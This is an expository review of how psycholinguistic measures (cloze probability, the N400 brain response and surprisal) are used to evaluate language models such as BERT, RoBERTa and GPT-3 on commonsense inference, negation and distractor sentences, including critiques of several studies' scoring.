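# Psycholinguistic Stimuli as Tests of Language Models: Cloze Completion, the N400 and Surprisal Across Layers

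## What cloze tests, brain responses and model probabilities measure

Psycholinguistics is the study of how people produce and understand language. Many of its experiments use sets of sentences that differ in one respect, which the researcher controls. Volunteers complete the sentences, or read them while electrodes on the scalp record their brain activity. Since the end of the 2010s, researchers have also run such sentences through language models, which assign a probability to every word that could fill a place in a text, and compared those probabilities with the volunteers' completions and brain responses.

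Cloze probability is the share of people who supply a particular word when asked to finish a sentence. The N400 is a brain response to a word as people read it. Surprisal measures how improbable the word is according to a language model. Researchers describe all three as measures of how expected a word is. That description is adequate for "sugar" after "I take coffee with cream and", but the measures give different results for many of the sentences that interest psycholinguists.

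### The cloze test

Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze procedure in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to see a broken figure as whole. Taylor removed words from a passage and had readers fill the gaps; the more gaps they could fill, the more readable the passage. Matuschak, in notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure", points out that Taylor chose the deletions at random, which later users of the term have often not done. Psycholinguists, for example, choose the gap themselves, usually at the end of a sentence, and ask each person for one word.

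The cloze norms that Peelle and colleagues published in 2020 cover 3,085 sentences and about 52,000 different completions, according to *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026). For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers are "hive", "swarm", "bee" and "nest". A sentence has high constraint when nearly everyone gives the same answer and low constraint when the answers are scattered.

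People doing a cloze test usually have no time limit, so they can use everything in the sentence before they answer. For this reason, *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) treats cloze as the best available standard for human prediction. Ettinger also warns that a cloze probability is not a true probability over a vocabulary. Each person writes one word, and a word's cloze score is the proportion of people who wrote it. If everyone in the sample finds "swarm" a close second to "hive", "swarm" may still score zero.

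### The N400

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages at the scalp. About ten million neurons must be active together before an electrode registers them, according to *Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024). The response to a single word is faint compared with other brain activity, so researchers present many words of the same kind and average stretches of the recording aligned to the moment each word appeared. Activity unrelated to the word tends to cancel out, leaving the event-related potential. The N400 is a negative deflection in this potential that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears.

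Kutas and Hillyard (1980) first reported the N400 in *Reading Senseless Sentences*. Their volunteers read 160 seven-word sentences, one word a second, with each word on the screen for a tenth of a second. A random quarter of the sentences had odd endings. These were moderately odd in one experiment ("He took a sip from the waterfall") and strongly odd in another, with different readers ("He took a sip from the transmitter"). The researchers placed electrodes at the front, crown and back of the head, and discarded trials on which the reader blinked or moved their eyes. They subtracted the average response to sensible endings from the average response to odd ones. The difference wave began at about 250 milliseconds and peaked near 400. All twelve readers of the strongly odd sentences showed it, and at the crown it reached 9.6 microvolts on average.

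The N400 surprised Kutas and Hillyard because unexpected events normally produce a positive wave, the P300. In a third experiment, every sentence ending made sense, but a quarter of the final words appeared in larger type. Readers responded to the larger words with late positive waves and no N400. Kutas and Hillyard suggested that the N400 might reflect a "second look" at a word that made no sense.

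That interpretation has not held up well, because every word evokes an N400, whether people read it, hear it or see it signed. The size of the N400 varies by degrees, and "larger" means more negative. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2024) dates the discovery of its link to cloze probability to 1984, when the same two researchers found that the N400 shrinks as a word's cloze probability rises. Some later studies put the strength of that correlation as high as 0.9.

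Most of the evidence suggests that the N400 is large by default and shrinks when the context supports a word, rather than growing as a word violates the reader's expectations more badly. A word on its own evokes a large N400, and so does a word in a sentence that gives no reason to expect it. Michaelov and colleagues cite several studies in which unlikely words evoked N400s of similar size whether or not readers strongly expected a different word. In "The bill was due at the end of the hour", for example, readers expect "month" instead of "hour". In "He kicked himself when he realized that he forgot the key", they have no strong expectation, since one can forget any number of things.

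*Lingering expectations*, an EEG study of words that readers expected but never saw, found that N400 amplitude for unexpected words differed by only 0.26 microvolts between strongly and weakly constraining sentences (95% confidence interval −0.45 to 0.96). The data show no reliable difference, though the interval allows for a modest one. Broken expectations did produce a small positive wave later, over the left front of the head. The 1980 result can be explained in a similar way. "Transmitter" may have evoked a larger N400 than "waterfall" because "sip" gives some support to a thing made of water, not because "transmitter" is a worse violation.

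Researchers still disagree about what the reduction reflects. On preactivation accounts, the context has already activated part of a word's meaning before the word arrives. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* presents these alongside integration accounts, on which a supportive context makes the word easier to fit into the sentence once it has arrived.

Grammatical errors usually evoke a different response from the N400. In *Brain potentials elicited by prose-embedded linguistic anomalies*, the stock example of a semantic error, "The cat will bake the food", evokes an N400, whereas "eating" after "The cat will" usually evokes a P600, a positive wave that peaks about 600 milliseconds after the word. Kutas and Hillyard (1983), in *Event-related brain potentials to grammatical errors and semantic anomalies*, had already found that grammatical errors in prose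 passages evoked smaller and less consistent responses than senseless words did, with a different distribution over the scalp. Researchers later recorded P600s after implausible words in grammatical sentences too, so the N400 and P600 do not divide neatly into responses to meaning and to grammar, as they had once seemed to.

### Surprisal

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

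surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The same formula converts cloze probabilities to surprisal, except when the probability is zero. If 18 of 30 people complete a sentence with the same word, its cloze probability is 0.6, or 0.74 bits. A word that one person writes has a cloze probability of 0.033, or 4.9 bits. A word that nobody writes has a cloze probability of zero, which has no logarithm, so its surprisal is not finite. A language model might give one such word a probability of 0.001, about 10 bits, and another 0.00001, nearly 17 bits, but both have a cloze probability of zero in this sample of 30 people. Researchers sometimes replace the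 zeros with a small made-up probability, but Michaelov and colleagues, who had a whole class of endings with zero cloze, judged that this creates other problems and used untransformed cloze instead.

The idea that surprisal is related to mental effort comes from Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*. Hale supposed that a reader keeps every grammatical analysis of the sentence so far, each with a probability, and that the effort of reading comes from ruling analyses out. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", nearly everyone treats "raced" as the main verb until the last word. "Fell" rules that out and leaves only a rarer structure, in which someone raced the horse past the barn and the horse fell. Using a toy grammar with rule probabilities from a sample of parsed text, Hale computed a predicted load of 5.9 at "fell" and no more than 1 at any earlier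 word.

Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived the same quantity from a different starting point. He defined a word's difficulty as how much the word forces the reader to revise a probability distribution over possible analyses of the sentence. Relative entropy measures this revision. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of each analysis's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. Suppose the analyses compatible with the next word have a total probability of one quarter. When the word arrives, the probabilities of all other analyses fall to zero, and the probability of each remaining analysis must quadruple for the total to return to one. Every remaining analysis has a ratio of 4, so the relative entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The word's probability was one quarter, so its surprisal is also 2 bits. Relative entropy and surprisal are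 equal for any word probability and any kind of analysis, provided that nothing outside the sentence changes at the same moment.

Levy's proof implies that if difficulty depends only on a word's probability, any two systems that assign the same probabilities predict the same difficulty, however they work internally. Levy calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck" between representations and difficulty. This did much to bring language models into the field, because researchers can take probabilities from a neural network without first settling how people represent grammar. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think the field has relied on this too heavily. They distinguish Surprisal Theory, a claim about why reading takes effort, from surprisal the metric, a number that can be computed from any model, and they show that models of similar size compute surprisal through quite different internal steps. Their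 objection does not refute Levy's proof, but it challenges the inference that the theory explains the data because a network's surprisal fits them.

Hale and Levy were concerned with how hard a sentence is to read, so whether surprisal also predicts the N400 is a separate empirical question. Michaelov and Bergen (2020), in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, give a reason to expect that it does. Surprisal depends only on the probability of the word that appeared. If "hour" and "key" each have a probability of 0.001, their surprisal is the same, however high a probability the model gave "month" in the sentence about the bill. The N400 follows the same pattern, and measures that take account of all the alternatives, such as entropy, predict it less well. In a later comparison of 37 models on six N400 datasets, Michaelov and Bergen found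 that surprisal fitted better than raw probability on all six, although a curve somewhat flatter than the logarithm fitted better still on four.

### Reading a probability out of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which outputs a new vector for every token. After the last layer, an output step converts a token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model then converts these scores into probabilities. Researchers usually calculate surprisal from these probabilities. They can also study earlier layers, either by applying the output step to those layers' vectors (the logit lens) or by measuring how unusual the vectors are (Gaussian surprisal, which is not a word probability).

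Autoregressive models, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and Pythia, learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it. To score a sentence-final word, the researcher feeds in the sentence and reads off the probability of the last word given the words before it. Masked models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learn to fill a blank using the words on both sides, so the researcher replaces the last word with a blank and reads off that word's probability.

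The text after the blank affects what a model predicts. Ettinger placed a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker there to make BERT more likely to predict a single word than the beginning of a phrase. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues gave RoBERTa the unfinished sentence with a blank at the end, which they acknowledge differs slightly from how the model was trained. Autoregressive models get no sign that the sentence is about to end. After "It's hard to admit when one is", such a model has to give some probability to "in", as the start of "in the wrong", but a person asked for the last word would not write "in". This slight difference between the tasks accounts for some of the gap between cloze and model probabilities.

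Tokenizers may split longer or rarer words into several tokens. With an autoregressive model, the surprisal of such a word is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, each calculated given everything before it. This is equivalent to multiplying the tokens' probabilities. If the first token has a probability of 0.1 and the second, given the first, has 0.5, the word has a probability of 0.05 and a surprisal of 3.3 + 1 = 4.3 bits. Masked models have no equally clear procedure, which is one reason Michaelov and Bergen compared only autoregressive models. Researchers can also exclude items with words that would be split. Ettinger removed every item whose expected word was missing from BERT's vocabulary, which cut one set from 40 items to 34 and another from 120 sentences to 88.

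### Controlled sentences

It is hard to tell from ordinary text which information a language model uses to predict a word, because likely words also tend to be common, plausible and related to the words around them. A model could assign the right probability using any of these properties. Psycholinguists had the same problem with human readers and addressed it by writing sentences in which these properties vary separately.

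Michaelov and colleagues, for example, used materials adapted from an earlier experiment, with 125 sentence beginnings and four endings for each. At least 35 students completed each beginning, and at least 30 others rated the finished sentences for plausibility from 1 (very plausible) to 5 (very implausible).

| Ending | Example: "It's hard to admit when one is …" | Mean cloze over the set | Mean plausibility rating |
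|---|---|---|---|
| Best completion | wrong | 49.8% | 1.4 |
| Related to the best completion | incorrect | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| Unrelated to it | lonely | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| Implausible | screened | 0% | 4.3 |

The related and unrelated endings are equally rare as answers and equally plausible, but the related endings are closer in meaning to the best completion. If readers respond to the two differently, that closeness is the likely reason. Other designs keep the same words and change only their order, or add a single "not".

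Such sentences suit tests of language models for much the same reasons. If a model relies on a superficial cue, such as which words often occur together, researchers can detect this because it will treat two sentences alike when they share the cue but differ in meaning. Human data already exist for the same items. Since the task is to predict a word in its context, the model needs no extra training that might teach it the answer. However, the sets that Ettinger assembled contain only a few dozen items each, so a handful of sentences can change a percentage substantially.

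### When cloze and the N400 disagree

The four endings also show how widely cloze probability and the N400 can diverge. "Wrong" and its counterparts had a mean cloze probability about twenty times that of "incorrect" and its counterparts. Yet when Michaelov and colleagues recorded EEG from fifty volunteers, the average responses to the two kinds of ending were nearly the same. The unrelated endings evoked a clearly larger N400 than the related ones, although their cloze probability was the same.

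Time probably explains part of the difference. Someone filling in a blank can reread the sentence and think, whereas the N400 reflects what the brain has made of the context within 400 milliseconds of seeing the word. The format of the cloze test may also contribute, because a person who has both "wrong" and "incorrect" in mind can write only one of them. Either way, "human-like" could mean resembling people's written answers or resembling their brain responses. A model that gave "incorrect" nearly the same probability as "wrong" would be far from the written answers and close to the brain responses.

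Researchers have tested models against both people's considered answers and the N400. Ettinger deliberately chose sentences where the considered answers reflect something that the N400 does not, and asked whether BERT could do better than the N400. Michaelov and Bergen asked whether a model's surprisal rises and falls where the N400 does. A model that ignores a distinction the N400 also ignores fails the first kind of test but passes the second.

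## BERT on sentence endings that need commonsense

Ettinger's suite has three sets of sentences, each from a published EEG experiment in which the N400 was less sensitive than people's considered answers. One set requires commonsense inference. Another swaps who did what to whom, and BERT usually favoured the right order, though by small margins. The third adds "not" to simple statements like "A robin is a bird", and BERT always gave the false ending the higher probability.

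Ettinger expected these sets to be hard because a model that uses only part of the information in a sentence should predict the wrong words. Ettinger wanted to find out what information BERT can use when it predicts a word, and does not claim that BERT processes sentences as people do.

The suite evaluates a model in three ways. Accuracy is the share of contexts in which the expected word is the model's first guess, or one of its top five. The preference test compares the probabilities of a good ending and a bad one, regardless of how they rank among the model's guesses. Ettinger also read the top guesses to see what kinds of mistakes the model made.

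### Lipstick, mascara, bracelet

The commonsense set comes from an experiment that Kara Federmeier and Marta Kutas published in 1999. Each item has two sentences. In the first sentence of one item, a man complains that after a woman kissed him he could not get the red color off his face. The second sentence is "He finally just asked her to stop wearing that", and the expected ending is "lipstick". The wrong endings are "mascara", from the same category, and "bracelet", from a different one.

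To get "lipstick", a reader must work out what leaves a red mark after a kiss, and then see that the request in the second sentence follows from the complaint in the first. The second sentence helps little by itself, since a person can stop wearing almost anything. The expected word also never appears earlier in the item, so a model cannot succeed by copying. Ettinger contrasts this with LAMBADA, an older test in which models supply the last word of a passage. More than 80% of LAMBADA passages already contain the answer.

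The expected endings had a mean cloze probability of .74, the same-category endings .004 and the different-category endings .001. Although people were almost equally unlikely to produce a same-category ending such as "mascara" or a different-category ending such as "bracelet", the same-category endings evoked a smaller N400. *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* gives another item from the experiment, about planting rows of "palms", "pines" or "tulips" along a driveway to make a hotel look like a tropical resort. Here "pines" evoked a smaller N400 than "tulips". Federmeier and Kutas explained this by supposing that memory stores a category as a network of features. A context that leads readers to expect palms activates the features of palms, many of which pines share.

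### What BERT predicted

Ettinger tested two versions of Google's 2018 model BERT, BERT-base (110 million parameters) and BERT-large (340 million). BERT-large ranked the expected word first in 12 of the 34 contexts (35.3%) and in its top five in 18 (52.9%). BERT-base ranked it first in 8 and in its top five in 18. The expected words had a mean cloze of .74, so a person picked at random would give the expected word about three times in four.

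On the easier preference test, BERT-large gave the expected word a higher probability than either wrong ending in 27 contexts (79.4%), and BERT-base did so in 25 (73.5%). When Ettinger required the expected word to lead by more than .01, the scores fell to 20 contexts (58.8%) for BERT-large and 15 (44.1%) for BERT-base. She considered this threshold lenient because the average gap in cloze was about .74. She concluded that BERT can usually tell the endings apart but is much less sensitive to the difference than people are.

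The last part of that conclusion depends on measuring the gap by subtraction. Suppose a model gives "lipstick" a probability of .009 and "mascara" .0001. The difference is below .01, so the model fails the item, although "lipstick" is ninety times as probable, a gap of about 6.5 bits of surprisal. BERT spreads its probability over some 30,000 tokens, including many reasonable words that no volunteer wrote, so small absolute gaps are likely even where it ranks the endings correctly. The accuracy scores do not have this problem, and they are also well below human accuracy.

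Some of BERT-large's wrong guesses fitted the second sentence but missed the inference from the first. In one item, Pablo has lumber to cut for some shelves and asks to borrow something of his neighbor's. The top guesses were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". In another, heavy snow has trapped the family car, and the guesses for what Albert's father hands him included "note", "letter" and "gun". In a third, a child at the zoo asks whether somebody painted the black and white stripes on an animal. The first guess for the animal was "cat", followed by "person", and "zebra" was not in the top five.

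### Inference or cue words

The model could give the correct answer without making the inference, since "touchdown" in the first sentence might be enough to produce "football" in the second. Ettinger tested this by altering the items in two ways. One control shuffled the words of the first sentence, which keeps every cue word but destroys the message. Different shuffles give different results, so she averaged over 100 of them. The other control cut the second sentence down to the two words before the blank, such as "game of".

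| Context given to BERT-large | Expected word first | Expected word in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35.3% | 52.9% |
| First sentence shuffled | 17.4% | 39.2% |
| Second sentence cut to two words | 17.6% | 32.4% |
| Both | 10.0% | 21.3% |

Scrambling the word order or removing the more distant words of the second sentence each halved the number of items on which BERT ranked the right word first, so BERT does use both kinds of information. Part of the drop may come from scrambled text being unlike most of BERT's training data. But with both changes at once, top-five accuracy was still two-fifths of what it had been. Many of the items BERT still got right contain a word closely tied to the answer, such as "checkmate" for chess, "touchdown" for football and "stone-washed" for jeans. BERT may have got these right by association alone.

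Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, measured how much a single related word helps BERT predict another. People respond faster to "pilot" just after seeing "airplane" than after "table", an effect called semantic priming. Misra and colleagues took 2,112 triples of a target, a related word and an unrelated word from a large collection of human reaction times. They put either the related or the unrelated word, followed by a full stop, in front of a sentence with the target blanked out, as in "airplane. I want to become a ___". They then subtracted BERT's surprisal at "pilot" after "airplane" from its surprisal at "pilot" after "table", so a positive number means that the related word helped. They also sorted the sentences into ten groups by how strongly each one already pointed to a single word.

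The related word helped most when the sentence gave no other clue, as in "the last word of this sentence is ___", and synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category helped more than other related words. The benefit shrank as the sentences became more constraining, and in the most constraining ones the related word often made the expected word less likely. With "meteorite" in front, BERT-large completed "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast" with "bacon" at a probability of .78. With "pork" in front, "bacon" fell out of the top five and "eggs" ranked first at .20. In another sentence, "painting" had a probability of .79 after the unrelated "champagne" but only .10 after "drawing", when "drawing" itself had a probability of .88.

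Misra and colleagues point out that people also show less priming in constraining sentences. Their result suggests why cue words could matter so much in the commonsense set. The kiss and the red mark narrow the answer to one or two words for a person, but much less for a model that cannot make the inference. A single associated word has the most influence when the sentence offers few other clues.

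Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the noise*, asked the converse question, whether irrelevant words can spoil an answer that a model otherwise gets right. A basic item was "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is ___". They kept only items on which every model they tested ranked the correct capital above the others in the set, so later errors could not be attributed to a lack of geographical knowledge. They then inserted up to three distractors, some related to the question ("Rowan lives in Indonesia") and others not ("Rowan drives a car"). Mentioning Rowan's country should not affect a model that has registered where Sebastian lives, but it will affect one that responds to a recently mentioned country and the word "capital".

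A single related distractor clearly reduced accuracy in every model, including both sizes of BERT and all four sizes of GPT-2. RoBERTa-large was least affected. Adding more related distractors reduced accuracy little further, and a couple of models recovered somewhat, perhaps because models learn to give less weight to items in a list. Unrelated distractors also lowered the probability of "Paris", but accuracy stayed very high, falling gradually as more were added. Pandia and Ettinger conclude that superficial cues drive much of what these models predict.

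### Later models

The scores on the 34 contexts are outdated. *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested many more models on the set and reported top-five accuracies from 17.6% to 85.3%. RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT trained on ten times as much text, reached 82.4%. The largest version of ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in each layer, scored highest. Lialin and colleagues conclude from all their tasks that size does not predict performance within a model family, but on this set every step up in size raised the score in both generations of ALBERT, in RoBERTa and in Google's T5, and only the two BERTs tied.

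Their preference results are much harder to accept:

| Model | Expected word in top five | Expected word above both wrong endings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 52.9% | 79.4% |
| DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 82.4% | 29.4% |
| ALBERT v2, largest | 85.3% | 32.4% |
| T5-xl | 58.8% | 14.7% |

Choosing at random among three endings would give 33%, and all 19 models outside the BERT family scored below that. The top-five and preference figures are also hard to reconcile. RoBERTa-large had the expected word in its top five in 28 contexts but ranked it above both wrong endings in only 10. In at least 18 contexts, a wrong ending such as "mascara" or "bracelet" must therefore have outranked one of the five likeliest words in the whole vocabulary. A scoring error seems more likely than a real preference for those endings. Tokenizers differ in how they treat the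 space before a word, which may have led to the wrong tokens being looked up. The top-five figures look sound, but the preference figures for models other than BERT should not count as evidence about commonsense.

Lialin and colleagues also found that removing the full stop after the blank lowered BERT's top-five accuracy from 52.9% to 3%, or one context out of 34, and RoBERTa-base's from 70.1% to 47.1%. Each item requires the same inference with or without the full stop, so a low score may mean only that the model predicted something other than a word in the last position.

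Some of the answers scored as wrong were also good. In one item, Rosaline gleefully announces checkmate, and the text ends "She was getting to be really good at ___". The expected answer is "chess", but several models offered "this", "that" or "it". Lialin and colleagues judged 79.4% of T5-xl's predictions plausible, while the scoring counted only 58.8% as correct. In another item, a child claims to be an animal like Eeyore, and the expected answer is "donkey". Only one of the paper's authors could complete it. Human cloze answers are subject to the same ambiguity, though it would be odd for a person to complete the chess item with "this".

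"House" is not open to the same quibble, since nobody borrows a house to cut lumber, but a model scored 29 out of 34 in 2022, so it is hard to argue that language models cannot make these inferences. Distraction has remained a problem for longer. *Sorting through the noise* dealt with models that had at most 1.6 billion parameters, yet *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, still easily go wrong when irrelevant material surrounds a question. The distractors range from random documents and unrelated chat to "hard negatives", which resemble useful evidence. The paper tries four remedies: better prompts, better selection of what goes into the context, and two kinds of further training, for which it builds a dataset of questions with and without distractors and hints. The results show that the weakness outlasted BERT,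 but these are longer question-answering tasks, so they do not show that a current model would fail on the sentences about Sebastian and Rowan.

### Borrowed sentences

Ettinger dropped the six contexts whose expected word was not in BERT's vocabulary, which skewed the set towards more common words. She also replaced a couple of wrong endings with others from the same category, and no brain data exist for the replacements.

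The set has 34 contexts, so each one changes a model's score by almost three percentage points. BERT-large's 18 top-five successes have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 69%. BERT-large and BERT-base differ by four contexts in how often they rank the expected word first, which could easily be chance. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large differ by ten contexts in the top-five count, which is less likely to be chance. Lialin and colleagues describe the statistical power of such sets as very small. Ettinger accepts that conclusions from them must be modest and that other wordings might give other results, but she defends them for the control that hand-written sentences offer.

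Pandia and Ettinger instead generated 40,928 items from templates, which gave them full control over the distractors and enough items to compare many conditions. However, the items use only four sets of word pairs (countries and capitals, professions and their objects, monuments and countries, sports and their scoring) and six personal names, so they amount to far fewer than 40,000 independent tests. The sentences are also stilted, and relating Paris to France is simpler than working out why someone should stop wearing lipstick.

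Ettinger put the items and their expected answers on GitHub, so any model trained on web text since then may have seen them. The shuffling control would not detect a memorized item, because scrambling the words would disrupt both recall and inference. A near-perfect score from a current model is therefore hard to interpret unless the model does equally well on newly written sentences of the same design. Contamination does not explain BERT's failures, because BERT came out before the suite and contamination should mostly raise scores.

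## Negation and quantifiers

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth but leaves its other words as closely related as before. "Robin" and "bird" are as related in the false sentence "A robin is not a bird" as in the true sentence "A robin is a bird". Replacing "most" with "few" or "often" with "rarely" has a similar effect. Such sentences can show whether a response to a word depends on its relation to nearby words or on the meaning of the whole sentence.

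### The N400 after "is not a"

In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) showed volunteers sentences in three parts, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle", and had them indicate by hand whether each was true or false. Kutas and Hillyard had reported the N400 three years earlier, and Fischler and colleagues thought it might reflect a process that checks whether a statement is valid. If so, the last word of a false sentence should evoke a larger negative response than the last word of a true one, whether or not the sentence contains "not".

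In sentences without "not", false endings evoked a more negative response than true ones from about 250 to 450 milliseconds after the last word appeared. This pattern reversed in sentences with "not", so "vehicle" evoked the more negative response after both "A sparrow is a" and "A sparrow is not a". Fischler and colleagues concluded that the response reflects a mismatch between the two nouns, which the reader registers before working out whether the sentence is true.

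Earlier reaction-time experiments had found a similar pattern. People take longer to reject a false affirmative sentence than to accept a true one, but with negative sentences they are slower on the true ones. A standard explanation is that readers split a negative sentence such as "a sparrow is not a vehicle" into a supposition ("a sparrow is a vehicle") and a denial of it. They compare the supposition with what they know before they apply the denial. They therefore find a mismatch in false affirmatives and true negatives, the same two kinds of sentence that evoked the larger negativity.

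In other sentences, however, the N400 does depend on facts. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* describes an experiment by Hagoort and colleagues on sentences such as "Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded", which is true. "White", which makes the sentence false, evoked a larger N400 than "yellow", and "sour", which makes it senseless, evoked the largest. So readers can use world knowledge within 400 milliseconds, and it is unclear why "not" had no effect in that time.

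### Negation that has a point

In *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) suspected that the true negative sentences in earlier experiments might have enlarged the N400 simply because they were strange things to say. People usually deny things that a listener might otherwise believe, as in "A whale is not a fish". A sentence like "A robin is not a tree" is strange because no listener is likely to think that a robin is a tree.

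Nieuwland and Kuperberg wrote 320 sets of four sentences, true and false, with and without a negation. Thirty students each rated some of the sentences, up to the critical word, for truth and for whether somebody would naturally say them in a real conversation. The researchers then kept the 120 sets with the most natural true negative sentences and the 120 with the least natural. "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" belongs to the natural group, and "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" to the unnatural one. Out of 5, the true negative sentences averaged 4.5 for truth in the natural group and 4.8 in the unnatural group, but 3.9 and 1.9 for naturalness.

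Nieuwland and Kuperberg analysed EEG recordings from 24 other students, who read the sentences without judging their truth. In the natural sets, false words evoked a larger N400 than true ones, and "not" did not change the size of this effect. In the unnatural sets, false words evoked a larger N400 only in affirmative sentences. After "Bulletproof vests aren't very", the true word "dangerous" evoked about as large an N400 as the false word "safe". Nieuwland and Kuperberg suggest that readers expect a word that makes the sentence both true and worth saying, such as "comfortable" or "cheap".

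The supposition-and-denial account predicts that true words will evoke the larger N400 in all negative sentences, but they did not in either group. True and false words evoked similar responses in the unnatural sets, which therefore did not reproduce Fischler's reversal. One possible reason is that "robin" is much more closely related to "bird" than to "tree", whereas "safe" and "dangerous" are more evenly related to bulletproof vests. Nieuwland and Kuperberg also mention differences in task, presentation speed and word repetition, and they do not rule out that people process negation in two stages under some conditions.

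The task is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* cites an experiment by Kaup and colleagues in which people read a sentence like "The star is not above the plus", saw a picture, and said only whether the sentence had mentioned the pictured objects, not whether it was true. They still responded faster after false negative sentences than after true ones. However, the experiment measured response times, not N400s.

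Negation may not affect the N400 even when it is informative. *Informative Use of Negation* had volunteers guess the meanings of invented words in a setting where "not" was highly informative, but describes the N400 as "blind" to it. The paper cites three earlier studies in which negation did not affect the N400 and three, all with natural uses of negation, in which it did. A model's probabilities could therefore resemble human N400s in some negative sentences and not in others.

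### BERT on the same sentences

Ettinger's negation set combines the materials of both experiments and judges endings by truth instead of cloze probability. She took 18 nouns from Fischler's list and paired each with a category that fits and one that does not, as in "A robin is (not) a" followed by "bird" or "tree". She added 16 contexts from Nieuwland and Kuperberg, half natural and half less natural. Because "A robin is not a" has countless true endings, she tested negative sentences only by whether the model gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one, and did not score its top guesses.

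| Sentences (number of contexts) | BERT-base favours true ending | BERT-large favours true ending | Which word evoked the smaller N400 in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, affirmative (18) | 100% | 100% | True |
| Simple, negative (18) | 0% | 0% | False |
| Natural, affirmative (8) | 62.5% | 75% | True |
| Natural, negative (8) | 87.5% | 100% | True |
| Less natural, affirmative (8) | 75% | 75% | True |
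| Less natural, negative (8) | 0% | 0% | Neither |

In every simple sentence, with or without "not", BERT gave the higher probability to the ending that had evoked the smaller N400 on average. It therefore favoured the false ending in every simple negative sentence. On the natural sentences BERT mostly favoured the true endings, again in line with the N400. The two differed only on the less natural negative sentences, where true and false words evoked similar N400s but BERT favoured the false ending every time. BERT was even less sensitive to "not" than the N400 was on these sentences, although there were only eight contexts and the EEG results come from a much larger set.

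BERT's guesses for the simple sentences barely changed when Ettinger added the negation. BERT-large's top two guesses after "A robin is a" were "bird" and "robin", and after "A robin is not a" they were "robin" and "bird". This makes its success on natural sentences look less secure. After "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", its top five included both "easy" and "difficult", and it proposed "romantic" for a fast-food dinner on a first date whether the sentence contained "is" or "isn't". Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself helped the model and thinks natural statements are more common in its training text.

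It is debatable how much a score of 0% reveals about what BERT has learned. BERT learned to predict words that appear in text, and hardly anyone writes either "A robin is not a bird" or "A robin is not a tree". The test counts the true sentence as right, but truth is a poor guide to which of the two is more likely to occur. Ettinger also points out that negation often does not lead to clear predictions, so a model trained to predict may have little opportunity to learn what "not" implies. This explains the failure, but the failure still matters if someone relies on the model to distinguish true statements from false ones.

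### Other models and a larger set

Lialin and colleagues ran the same items through other model families and reported that RoBERTa-large favoured the true ending in 33.3% of the simple negative sentences and 66.7% of the affirmative versions. BERT scored 0% and 100%. RoBERTa-large's higher score on the negative sentences may not reflect better handling of negation, because both models' scores add up to 100%. A model that ignores "not" will always produce that total, since it will favour the same word in both versions of a sentence and be right about exactly one of them. RoBERTa-large also had the correct category in its top five for 94.4% of the affirmative sentences, which is hard to reconcile with 66.7% on the easier two-way choice. The same kind of inconsistency made the preference scores for the commonsense set doubtful.

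Lialin and colleagues warn that scores above zero can mislead. One version of ALBERT scored 27.8% on the negative sentences mainly because it was bad at the affirmative ones. It predicted "vegetable" after both "An ant is a" and "An ant is not a", and it changed its prediction in only 5.5% of cases when the sentence became negative. RoBERTa-large changed its prediction in 33% of cases, which they take as a sign that masked models might be able to learn sensitivity to negation.

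Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, suspected that 18 sentence pairs were too few, so they built two larger negation sets. They made the first, with 770 pairs, by filling Fischler's template with more nouns and categories. For the second, they prompted GPT-3 for new examples and removed the bad ones by hand, which left 750 pairs. They then measured the accuracy and sensitivity of 22 models. Accuracy is the share of affirmative sentences for which the right category is among the model's top five guesses. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which adding "not" changes the model's top guess.

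| Model | Accuracy: original / template / GPT-3-written | Sensitivity: original / template / GPT-3-written |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 100% / 65.1% / 53.8% | 33.3% / 53.5% / 40.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.4% / 63.4% / 53.7% | 50.0% / 64.5% / 69.5% |
| T5-xl | 83.3% / 60.9% / 60.9% | 66.7% / 68.2% / 70.0% |
| GPT-3 | 94.4% / 65.9% / 63.3% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

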